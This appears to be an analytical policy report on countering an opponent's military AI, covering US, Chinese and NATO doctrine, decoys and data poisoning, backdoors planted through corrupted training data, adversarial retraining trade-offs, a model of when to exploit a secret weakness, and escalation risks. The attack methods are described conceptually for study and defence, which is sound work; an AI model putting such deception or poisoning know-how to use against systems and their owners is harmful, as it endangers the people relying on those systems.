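Both sides also gain from exaggeration. Overstating the autonomy of drones may help a force persuade its enemy that jamming is pointless, or help a manufacturer win orders. Claims of successful deception can make the enemy's soldiers distrust equipment that works. A defender may exaggerate the success of its jamming to reassure the public, or exaggerate its limits to get more missiles. Beskrestnov's statement about Kyiv included both messages. He said that Ukraine makes its own jamming systems but depends on its partners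 for effective missiles. This is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make the statement false.

Claims about numbers are easier to check than claims about software, but they still vary widely. After the airfield attack in June 2025, Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while US officials told Reuters that up to 20 were hit, with about 10 destroyed. *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video* (Newdick, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Ukraine's security service claimed its drones had struck at least 15 parked aircraft during 2025, though this count may not cover the same operations as the June figures.

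Reports from exercises have similar limits, since the army that ran the exercise usually decides what to release, as with China's exercises at Zhurihe. After Kosovo, investigators could count the wrecks. To establish that a decoy had fooled a learned model, investigators would need to recover the model, run it on the drone's recorded sensor data, and see whether it made the same mistake.

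## What do armed forces say about countering an opponent's AI?

The US Defense Science Board (2020) struggled to find American government programmes devoted to defeating enemy autonomous systems. Agencies were focused on fielding their own autonomous systems and paid "very little attention" to an opponent's. The main exception was defence against drones, which already had many programmes.

The Defense Science Board consists of nearly 50 retired military, government and industry leaders, according to *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary* (Armistead, 2020). It advises the Pentagon but does not make policy. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* had urged the Pentagon to prepare to counter adversaries' autonomous systems, so the 2020 finding also suggests that the earlier advice had achieved little.

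The Board defined counter-autonomy as anything that could make an autonomous system fail in its mission. This includes confusing its sensors, corrupting its data, breaking into its software, making its operator stop trusting it and physically destroying it. That definition covers almost any air-defence missile, and the Pentagon already has many of those, so the Board's complaint makes more sense as a claim about the narrower work of finding out how an enemy's system makes decisions and where it goes wrong.

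### What the Board recommended

The public summary groups the recommendations under six headings:

- **Leadership:** Appoint one senior official for counter-autonomy, separate from the leadership for autonomy but with equal authority.
- **Capability:** Adapt existing weapons, create an opposing force that mimics enemy autonomy, set up red teams to look for weaknesses, and fund research.
- **Intelligence:** The Board withheld this part as sensitive.
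- **Assurance:** Enforce guidelines for making AI resilient, and test systems against counter-autonomy throughout their service life.
- **Policy:** Protect US autonomous weapons, support exports and check that imports are safe.
- **Talent:** Recruit more specialists, give them a career path, and teach counter-autonomy at the service academies.

The Board wanted a separate leader to ensure "independent thinking". It took as its model the community of specialists who work on stealth aircraft and on ways to detect them. This makes sense because people whose job is to field a drone have little incentive to show how easily it fails.

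The missing intelligence section probably matters most, because success in the Go and poker experiments depended on access to the opponent's program or a long record of its play. The public recommendations cover who should do the work and how to practise it, but not how to learn what is inside an enemy's system. The full report is not publicly available. The Defense Science Board's publication list includes a download number for the summary and an instruction to contact the Board for the rest.

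The Board also wanted work on "counter-counter autonomy". If an enemy puts out decoys to fool a US drone searching for tanks, the decoys are counter-autonomy, and teaching the drone to ignore them is counter-counter autonomy. The summary confusingly also uses the term for something adversaries do to US weapons. The practical advice is that engineers should check the integrity of every component throughout a system's life, because an enemy may have interfered with any of them.

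### What has the United States done since?

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) the year before the Board reported, to fund defences against adversarial examples and data poisoning. A later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a red team that can attack US battlefield AI in realistic conditions. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* lists GARD among the foundations of an American response to Chinese counter-AI, along with TrojAI, an intelligence-community programme that looks for hidden backdoors in models.

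All three programmes mainly aim to protect American systems. Some of the lessons also apply to attack, because a red team that learns how one image classifier fails may recognise similar weaknesses in others, especially if both sides build on the same public models. But this general skill does not replace knowing which model a particular enemy weapon uses.

The US Army's plans are more openly about fooling an enemy. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. A decoy robot might deceive a human observer, a radar or a learned model, so this is not necessarily a plan to counter AI, but it could become one with little change to the robot.

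Defence against drones remains the best-supported part of the field. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive to speed up this work, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). In November, he released a corrected copy of guidance intended to shorten approvals for buying and fielding anti-drone weapons, as *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports. Both measures fit the pattern the Board described six years earlier.

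The new organisations also put fielding their own systems first. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its approved mission, which is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win the "cost exchange". Staff could read "autonomous warfare" to include defeating an enemy's autonomous systems, but the mission statement does not mention it.

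Another reform goes against the Board's advice about separate leadership. In July 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems" (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Combining the jobs could help drone builders learn from the people who stop drones, but it could also leave nobody senior and independent enough to report that a favoured drone is easy to fool.

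The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) comes closer to the Board's intelligence recommendation. It orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies and their uses. This is a necessary first step towards exploiting their weaknesses, but the memorandum orders no further steps. Most of it is about adopting AI faster and securing it, including a test range and joint red-team exercises with companies. It provides for a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

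Spending figures don't reveal much about counter-AI. *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm, 2020) cites a US budget proposal for 2021 with $841 million in direct spending on AI, about 0.1% of the total. That figure excluded AI inside individual weapons programmes. Counter-AI spending would be even harder to separate out, because the same decoy, jammer or missile can work against machines with and without AI.

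### What does Directive 3000.09 require?

Directive 3000.09, the binding American rule on autonomous weapons, covers failures of US weapons but not how to exploit failures in anyone else's. The Department of Defense requires tests to provide confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If the weapon includes AI, its developers must also make it resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing.

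Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. They need a new review if expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval. This rule is useful because a weapon can become unsafe or ineffective when the enemy changes, even if its software stays the same. How often the rule applies depends on how broadly the officials wrote the original approval. A weapon approved for use against "decoys" could face many new generations of decoys without another review.

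Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised systems that defend staffed bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided those systems fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not at people. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 needed an operator's approval to fire, so a similar arrangement today would probably count as semi-autonomous. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing requirements. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

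Another limit of the directive is that its definition of failure covers any loss of intended function, but it explains "minimizing" failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. If an enemy tricked a weapon into never firing, the weapon would have failed under that definition without causing an unintended engagement. The fielding tests do cover effectiveness, but the senior review is mainly a safeguard against hitting the wrong target.

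Software that only recommends targets is a larger gap, because the directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. That would make sense for dealing with enemy deception, since a false target on a commander's screen can lead to the same strike as one in a missile's seeker.

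NSPM-11's deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists January 2023 as the most recent update, and in July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the new one as pending. As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest one available to the public. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it.

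In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn part of the directive into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, and the department to keep a central record of failures and near misses. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds, and the testing requirement won't achieve much if the office can't afford the tests.

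*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The watchdog surveyed projects that included target recognition and counter-camouflage, which are obvious places for an enemy to try deception.

### China's three targets

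Writers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), discuss attacks on enemy AI much more directly. Defense One describes a concept of "counter-AI warfare" set out in *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper. The concept divides an enemy's AI into three targets:

| Target | Purpose of the attack | Closest term in Western research |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Make the system learn from or act on false information | Data poisoning, decoys and spoofing |
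| Algorithms | Exploit weaknesses in how the model reaches an answer | Adversarial examples and adversarial policies |
| Computing power | Destroy, disconnect or overload the machines that run the model | Physical attack, cyber-attack and jamming |

*PLA Daily* argued that attacking all three together is the most reliable approach. This is plausible if the attacks don't interfere with one another, because a defender who fixes one weakness still has to deal with the others, but they often will interfere. For example, decoys work only if the enemy's sensors detect them and its network passes the false report to someone who acts on it. If an attack on computing power shuts the network down, the decoys are wasted, so a force that wants to mislead an enemy has reason to leave some of the enemy's systems working.

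The categories also vary between sources. *PLA Daily* classes overloading computers as a "soft-kill" attack, while a 2024 study by PLA researchers uses the same label for corrupted data and hidden backdoors. This suggests a developing debate, since an established doctrine would probably use its main terms more consistently.

Counter-AI also has roots in older PLA thinking. Dahm writes that the PLA's overall strategy is to disable an opponent's information networks and then destroy the isolated forces with long-range weapons. If AI increasingly runs those networks, it becomes a target too. Chinese planners also expect the networks to become so complex that only AI can analyse and attack them in real time.

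### The exercise at Zhurihe

Defense One describes a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue force attacked the Red force's artillery and seemed to have destroyed it. When Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers called a halt and revealed that Blue had been shooting at decoys and had lost more than half its own artillery units. Red's commander said that dummy guns and imitation signals had drawn Blue's fire, which gave away the positions of Blue's guns.

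Defense One says the trick fooled Blue's sensors and its AI-assisted targeting, but the account doesn't separate the software's mistakes from those of the sensors or the officers who ordered the strike. Blue might have fired at the dummies even without AI, as NATO pilots fired at decoys in Kosovo. A convincing test would repeat the attack with the same decoys, with and without the targeting software, and compare how much ammunition Blue wasted.

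Red's success also depended on finding Blue's guns when they fired, which any army with suitable sensors could do. The exercise is good evidence that the PLA practises deception against a force equipped with AI, but we can't infer much from it about how well the deception works against the AI itself.

Other reported training and research is more defensive, and counts as counter-counter autonomy in the Board's terms. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in a drill, so that pilots had to tell them apart. A Chinese study from 2024 looked at how underwater vehicles could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys.

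Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor, and software for testing whether an AI model can be fooled. Defense One interprets these products as support for the PLA's concept, but armies bought decoys and camouflage long before they had AI, and companies need model-testing software to protect ordinary commercial services.

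### Teaching commanders when to overrule the machine

*PLA Daily* has also warned that commanders can become too dependent on AI and magnify the biases in its training data. It proposed putting deception into simulations and war games so that officers practise spotting bad advice. Instructors can then see when an officer overrides the software and ask why. Later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between the officer and the tool, which could undermine this training, because an officer who learns to think like the software may be less likely to notice its mistakes.

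Training people to distrust software also makes them reject some good advice. Suppose an officer rejects 80% of bad advice and 20% of good advice, and that rejecting bad advice always leads to a right decision and rejecting good advice to a wrong one. The officer will be right 80% of the time, however often the software is right. If the software is right 90% of the time, the officer would do better to follow it blindly. If enemy deception cuts its accuracy to 60%, the officer's judgement raises the share of right decisions from 60% to 80%.

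So overruling the machine helps in this example only when the machine is right less than 80% of the time, and the officer may not know whether that is the case. An enemy could also benefit from excessive suspicion. The Defense Science Board counted destroying an operator's trust as a form of counter-autonomy, and a few well-publicised deceptions might make officers ignore good advice for months. War games are useful only if they include plenty of cases where the software is right, because otherwise officers will learn from them always to override it.

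### How much authority do the Chinese articles have?

Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, describes Chinese military debates as lively and often contrarian. He calls articles in *PLA Daily* "far from authoritative guidance", although he later calls some commentaries in official PLA media authoritative. The military establishment tacitly endorses the articles by publishing them. They suggest that counter-AI is an acceptable and probably popular idea within the PLA, but on their own they don't show that commanders have orders, money or equipment to carry it out.

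China's 2019 defence white paper carries more weight because it is a government document. In Dahm's translation, it says there are signs that "intelligentized" warfare, meaning warfare that relies on AI, is emerging. This acknowledges a trend but is much less specific than the newspaper's list of targets.

Defense One's article is a further step removed, because it selects from Chinese sources to warn American readers about a "deception gap", and its choice of examples suits that argument. It also says that Directive 3000.09 codifies keeping people "decisively on top of the loop", but the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. This mistake about a publicly available American document is a reason for some caution about the article's summaries of Chinese ones.

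### NATO, Britain and Russia

NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. The public summary of the 2021 version warns that hostile states and groups will probably try to exploit weaknesses in allied AI, and calls on allies to protect it from interference and sabotage. This matches the defensive half of what the Defense Science Board recommended.

NATO's principles for responsible use include "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. The British Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, in a version dated November 2024, similarly calls for "appropriate human oversight" of the ministry's own AI. Human oversight can limit the damage when an enemy deceives a machine, but neither phrase describes how to deceive the enemy's AI.

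Russia's position is harder to determine from public statements. Dahm notes that Chinese military writers like to quote President Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will "rule the world", but the remark is about winning a technological race. Russia's use of decoy drones and jamming in Ukraine is better evidence of how it fights, though it doesn't show whether Russian doctrine treats an enemy's learned models as a separate target. Russia could have such a doctrine without publishing it.

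### Is China really more aggressive about this?

The public texts seem to show China planning to attack AI while Western governments talk about safety. Much of that contrast comes from comparing different kinds of document:

| Text | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board summary | Advice to the Pentagon | Defeating enemy autonomy and protecting US systems |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding US military policy | Preventing US weapons from failing dangerously |
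| NSPM-11 | Presidential order | Adopting and securing AI, with intelligence on foreign AI |
| *PLA Daily* articles | Commentary in an official newspaper | Attacking enemy AI and training commanders to spot errors |
| NATO's AI strategy | Agreed alliance policy | Responsible use and protection from interference |
| Joint Service Publication 936 | British ministry policy | Human oversight of British AI |

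The *PLA Daily* articles are most fairly compared with the Defense Science Board's summary, because both propose ideas that their armed forces may or may not adopt. Their content is very similar, as both discuss corrupting data, confusing sensors and physically destroying equipment, and both call for better training against deception. The Board also urged the United States to "prepare to exploit vulnerabilities and brittleness in adversary systems". China's equivalent of Directive 3000.09 would be an internal rule about how its own weapons must behave, and it might sound just as cautious as the American one.

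China and the United States seem to differ in emphasis. *PLA Daily* has covered the subject in several articles, and PLA units have reportedly practised deception against AI-assisted targeting. Published US policy since 2020 has concentrated on buying drones, shooting down drones and protecting US models. But the Board withheld its intelligence recommendations and NSPM-11 has a classified annex, which is where the United States would put any plans to exploit a particular enemy's AI.

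## How long does a known weakness last?

An opponent can use a weakness only until the owner removes it. To remove it, the owner has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, change the system, test the change and install it on every machine. Speeding up one of these steps may not help much if the others remain slow.

The US Navy uses underwater drones to look for mines, and updating the models that recognise targets used to take six months. In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, cut this to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports a later contract to continue the work and extend it beyond mines.

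The figure comes from the organisations that ran the project, and it covers only the update. If an enemy disguises a mine well enough to fool a drone, the Navy may not find out until a ship hits it. Old versions can also stay in use after an update. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) explains that systems relying on an old model's stored results may have to keep running it alongside the new one, so its flaws can persist for a long time.

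### Looking for weaknesses first

The owner can try to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, called for red teams to work closely with the Air Force's testers. It also explained that an enemy who corrupts the training data can plant a backdoor, a flaw that stays hidden until the model meets a particular trigger, and that testers can't try every possible trigger.

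Testing alone doesn't repair weaknesses, and a list of unrepaired ones is worth stealing. Testers also have to start again after each update. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness improved markedly from one language model to the next, but that most of the gain was lost in a minor update.

### What retraining costs

Engineers usually repair a weakness with adversarial training, adding adversarial examples labeled with the right answers to the training data. This makes a model harder to fool but usually less accurate on normal pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 30 hardened models classified about 73% of normal pictures correctly, 8.5 percentage points less than ordinary models of the same designs. When an attacker made small changes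 to the pixels, the hardened models classified 47% correctly.

Assuming an ordinary model gets every altered picture wrong, the hardened models would be right more often overall only if the attacker altered more than about 15% of the pictures. But an attacker would concentrate on the pictures that matter most, so hardening could be worthwhile at a much lower percentage.

Newer methods of protecting a model reduce its normal performance less. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested models that work out where a photograph was taken, a task similar to navigating by camera. The new method raised one model's score under attack from zero to 47% and lowered its normal score by 4.6 points. Ordinary adversarial training achieved a higher score under attack only when it lowered the normal score by 14.3 points.

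Hardening may also protect only against the attacks used in training. *LipSSD* (2026) warns of this for object detectors. The same problem affected the Go programs that beat old attackers but lost to new ones. The 2023 National Academies study concluded that defences designed for known attacks don't work against novel ones. It added that retraining on operational data gives the enemy a chance to influence what the model learns.

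A new version can be vulnerable to attacks that the old one resisted. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven hardened image classifiers in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the test pictures went from safe to vulnerable.

In one model update, the share of pictures on which attacks succeeded fell only from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.3% of the pictures became vulnerable and 7.2% became safe. An opponent who relied on a particular weakness could therefore lose it in an update that wasn't meant to remove it.

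About five-sixths of the vulnerable pictures stayed vulnerable, but that may overstate how often an old attack would still work. Angioni and colleagues designed new attacks for each model, which an opponent couldn't do without a copy of the new version. However, their models came from different research teams, and a routine update to a single model might change less.

### Mixing different models

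An owner can also run different models on different machines. Suppose an opponent has a 20% chance of finding a usable weakness in any one model. If the whole fleet uses one model, it has a 20% chance of being entirely vulnerable. If half the fleet uses a second model with unrelated flaws, that chance falls to 4%, but there is a 32% chance that exactly half the fleet is vulnerable. The expected share of vulnerable machines is 20% either way, so mixing models makes a total failure less likely without reducing the average loss.

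An owner who uses two models must train, test and repair both. The benefit also shrinks if the models share flaws, which is likely when they learn from similar data. Attacks transferred well between models in RAND's digital experiment, but rarely in the tests on real cars.

Another option is to have several models judge each input together. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) cites researchers who doubt that this makes systems truly robust. They argue that systems that adapt to familiar threats develop "hidden failure modes" that a new attack can trigger, and that combining algorithms doesn't solve this problem.

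The 2023 National Academies study also suggests considering "battle reserve" models, which are presumably models that a force keeps secret until a war, as armed forces already do with some radar settings. An opponent can't study a model it has never seen in action, but the owner also learns less about how that model behaves outside tests.

### Falling back safely

Since no repair is complete, engineers also try to limit the harm from errors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares an image classifier that is right 97% of the time with a common requirement for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. Existing machine-learning methods can't close that gap alone, so the rest of the system has to catch the errors. The study suggests backup sensors and models that output a measure of their uncertainty. But that measure may not help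 much against deliberate deception, since KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high in games it was about to lose.

A weapon can also do less when its information gets worse. In a scenario from the Modern War Institute, drones carry on with preprogrammed tasks after jamming cuts them off from their operators. The owner then has to decide when to restore the permissions a weapon has lost.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addressed this question in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. If a weapon loses permission to attack because of jamming and smoke, and its software restores full permission as soon as satellite navigation briefly recovers, an enemy who controls the interference can influence when the weapon is allowed to fire. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Under this rule, the weapon should regain a permission only after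 good information has lasted for some time, independent sensors agree, or an operator approves.

Many thermostats work similarly. One that turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C won't keep switching on and off around 20°C. Oktenli doesn't propose one setting for every weapon, because a defensive gun under mass attack needs to recover faster than a weapon searching for targets near civilians. Testers should record which permissions a weapon has throughout a simulated attack, as well as whether the attack fools its classifier.

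One objection to a cautious firing rule is that an enemy could jam continuously to create a safe area. Oktenli replies that letting a weapon fire on bad information doesn't defeat the jamming. The weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on the missing information, so it could still navigate, watch a target or pass on data. This is a good answer to the risk of hitting the wrong target, but under such a rule even a short interruption can stop a weapon from firing for much longer than the interruption lasts.

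### What can a human override fix?

A person can stop a machine that is failing in a way its designers did not foresee. The 2023 National Academies study recommended research on using human intervention to keep systems working under attack, but found that nobody understood well how these attacks affect people and AI working together.

If 60 drones arrive over five minutes and a supervisor needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, the supervisor can approve only 20. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every interception in a mass attack can cause more casualties than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance. A supervisor who can only cancel shots doesn't cause this delay, but has to spot a mistake within seconds.

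### Are learned flaws harder to repair than software bugs?

Hoffman writes that engineers cannot simply patch a learned flaw as they would a software bug. A trained model has no faulty lines of code to change, so engineers usually have to retrain it. Retraining to block one deception can make the model more vulnerable to another. Two leading researchers compared this to "whack-a-mole". Another team defeated 13 published defences.

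Some learned flaws are easier to fix. In 2019 researchers found that adding certain sequences of characters to malicious files made Cylance's antivirus product classify 84% of them as harmless. Cylance disputed how general the flaw was and said it fixed the problem shortly after hearing of it. Engineers can sometimes add an ordinary rule outside a model instead of retraining it, as researchers did to stop KataGo from passing too early.

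Software repairs are also less reliable than the comparison suggests. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair flaws in five software environments. After the agents had stopped the original attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 tests. Some of those tests covered unfinished work, and human programmers might have done better.

A patch works only where someone installs it, and an older study found that about 30% of published software vulnerabilities remained unpatched after a month. Flaws a model learned in training are probably harder to remove completely, but a force that retrains its models every few days could still fix some of them sooner than a careless company installs a patch.

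### When is a secret weakness worth using?

The chance of repair affects when an opponent will act. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, published a model of this choice in 2014. They had computer intrusions in mind, where using a secret weakness may reveal it but waiting gives the target time to find it. Their model has seven quantities:

- s is the stakes, or how much the present situation matters. The holder of the weakness knows today's stakes, but knows only how likely different stakes are in future.
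- T is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which the holder will use the weakness.
- G(T) is the average gain from using it when the stakes are at or above T.
- w is the discount. If w is 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today.
- S is stealth, the chance that the weakness will still work next year if the holder uses it now.
- P is persistence, the chance that it will still work next year if the holder waits.
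- V is the value of the weakness to its holder.

The value is:

V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV

The first half covers a year in which the stakes are high enough to act. The holder gains G(T) and keeps the weakness with probability S. The second half covers a year of waiting, when the holder gains nothing and keeps the weakness with probability P. V appears on both sides because a holder who still has the weakness next year faces the same choice again. The best threshold maximizes V.

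Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die, so each value from 1 to 6 is equally likely. They set w at 0.9 and S at half of P. At 10% persistence, the holder does best by using the weakness immediately, whatever the stakes. The best threshold rises to 3 at 80% persistence and to 4 at 100%.

Stealth has the opposite effect, because a holder who can probably use the weakness again has less reason to save it. With persistence fixed at 80%, raising stealth from 10% to 80% lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. Rare situations with very high stakes make it worth waiting longer.

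Someone who knows of a weakness is tempted to exploit it at lower stakes if it is likely to disappear soon. Axelrod and Iliev apply this to the market for undisclosed software flaws. As more people search for flaws, any given flaw is less likely to stay secret, so whoever holds it has reason to use it sooner. Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low, since an attacker may be waiting for a more important occasion.

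They discuss four cases:

| Case | Persistence | Stealth | Stakes | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges | Probably low | High | Very high | Early use made sense |
| Attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which they attribute to Iran | Not estimated | Low | High for Iran | Immediate use made sense |
| Routine Chinese cyber-espionage, which China denies | Possibly low | Moderate, but possibly high against some targets | Not especially high | Either possibility could explain early use |
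| China's 2010 halt of rare-earth exports to Japan | High | Very low | Probably no higher than in later disputes | China should have waited |

These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Axelrod and Iliev inferred most of the values from what happened, and when China's behaviour didn't fit, they concluded that China had made a mistake.

### Paulson and Griffin's criticism

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin call the model an excellent start but find it impractical. They think it defines stakes too vaguely, since every situation can look important in a polarised political debate. It also treats each year's stakes as unrelated to the last, although a crisis today makes a crisis tomorrow more likely.

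Their most important objection is that the model leaves out losses, such as the diplomatic harm after Germany discovered the alleged American bugging of Chancellor Merkel's phone. They warn that the model may therefore encourage governments to use cyber-weapons "early and often". Axelrod and Iliev write that estimates of gain should include losses, and that the planners of Stuxnet may have given too little weight to the precedent it set. But their equation has no separate term for losses, so losses are easy to forget.

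Paulson and Griffin replace stakes and thresholds with gains and losses that can change over time. If both stay constant or shrink steadily, the holder should use the weapon immediately or never. When gains vary at random, more variation favoured earlier use in one of their examples but often favoured waiting in their Stuxnet example. In their simulations, they also chose the best moment after the gains were known, which a real holder can't do.

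### Does the model fit a flaw in a weapon?

The basic choice is the same, but the numbers are harder to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that others independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years, which suggests a persistence close to 1. A flaw learned in training could last as long if nobody looks for it. But frequent retraining could remove it by accident, and an outsider may not know how often the owner retrains the system.

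Stealth depends on how the opponent uses the flaw. The owner might mistake one missed target for an ordinary error, but would surely investigate if a hundred drones missed at once. The model treats stealth as a fixed number, so it leaves out the opponent's choice between using the flaw sparingly and using it on a large scale.

The number of attempts matters too. Hoffman cites a security company's chief scientist, who calculated that an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99% chance of getting past a detector that catches 99% of attacks. Hoffman notes that fights involving autonomous weapons may be less frequent, which would give an opponent fewer chances to find a flaw or check that it still works.

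The model also leaves out partial fixes. After an update, a deception that used to work every time might work only half the time, and the opponent might not know. Testing it on a few machines would help the opponent find out, but could also alert the owner to the flaw.

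## Does exploiting an opponent's AI make escalation more likely?

Exploiting a flaw can make a battle less violent, since a drone that attacks a decoy in an empty field kills nobody. It could also cause escalation, depending on what else the machine does and what each government believes happened.

In a 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear risk, SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, distinguishes inadvertent escalation from deliberate escalation, which a state intends, and accidental escalation, which results from a mistake or an unauthorised action. Exploiting an opponent's AI could lead to escalation in four ways. A misled weapon could hit something its owner did not intend. The owner could mistake a malfunction for an attack. Machines on both sides could react to each other faster than people can intervene. A government that distrusts its systems could hand authority to lower commanders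 or to automation.

### When a misled weapon hits the wrong thing

A deception creates this problem only if it redirects a weapon towards something important, rather than just disabling it, and the victim retaliates instead of accepting that the strike was a mistake. The jamming over Kyiv on 2 December 2026 may have come close, since one of the buildings the drones damaged was the embassy of Germany, a NATO member.

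The worst case involves nuclear forces, which often share equipment with conventional ones. SIPRI's examples include Russia's Iskander launcher, which can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. If deception caused a drone to hit an Iskander instead of a fuel truck, Russia might think someone had begun to destroy its nuclear weapons.

However, experts at an Atlantic Council workshop thought governments would respond to the damage, whether or not AI had caused it. Kunertova (2026) describes the closed workshop in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. It was held in Washington as part of a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Policy experts and scholars considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones, and ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed.

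Participants tended to rank diplomacy and electronic warfare first, often together. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers came next, while economic sanctions were seen as a slower tool. Participants considered a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics the least likely response and the most escalatory, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable. The ranking doesn't measure escalation alone, because Kunertova also calls the top two responses the "most preferred", and people may prefer jamming simply because it works on drones.

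The participants concluded that the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties mattered more for escalation than the use of AI. They even thought that enemy troops nearby would be more escalatory than a swarm of AI drones. This is reassuring about the use of AI in itself, but not about deceived weapons, because if governments respond to casualties, a deceived drone that kills the wrong people is as likely to cause escalation as any other weapon that kills them.

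Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested how much casualties affect escalation. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams of US military planners. Each team had 30 minutes to decide how to respond after a fictional country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told that it was a drone, and three that it was a crewed plane whose four crew members had died. All three crewed-plane teams recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the crew had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three recommendations for strikes all came from the crewed-plane teams.

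Russia behaved similarly in 2015. It took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Tricking a drone into crashing is probably one of the less escalatory things an opponent can do to it. But Lin-Greenberg warns that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, particularly if they badly weaken a state's ability to operate. A correlated failure could cause those losses in one afternoon.

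### Attack or malfunction?

An owner whose drones' sensors suddenly fail may not know whether an enemy is responsible. Kunertova writes that complex AI systems are prone to accidents, which makes interference hard to distinguish from ordinary failure. This confusion leads to escalation only if the owner has to respond before finding out the cause and thinks an enemy is both able and willing to attack.

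A crisis makes the second condition much easier to meet. Suppose ordinary faults blind the drones on 1% of days without an attack, and an attack would blind them half the time. In peacetime, when the chance of an attack on a given day is 0.1%, a blinding is about 95% likely to be a fault. If a crisis raises that chance to 20%, the same event is about 93% likely to be an attack. The owner is right to become more suspicious, but about 7% of the blindings in the crisis would still be faults, and those could start a war by mistake.

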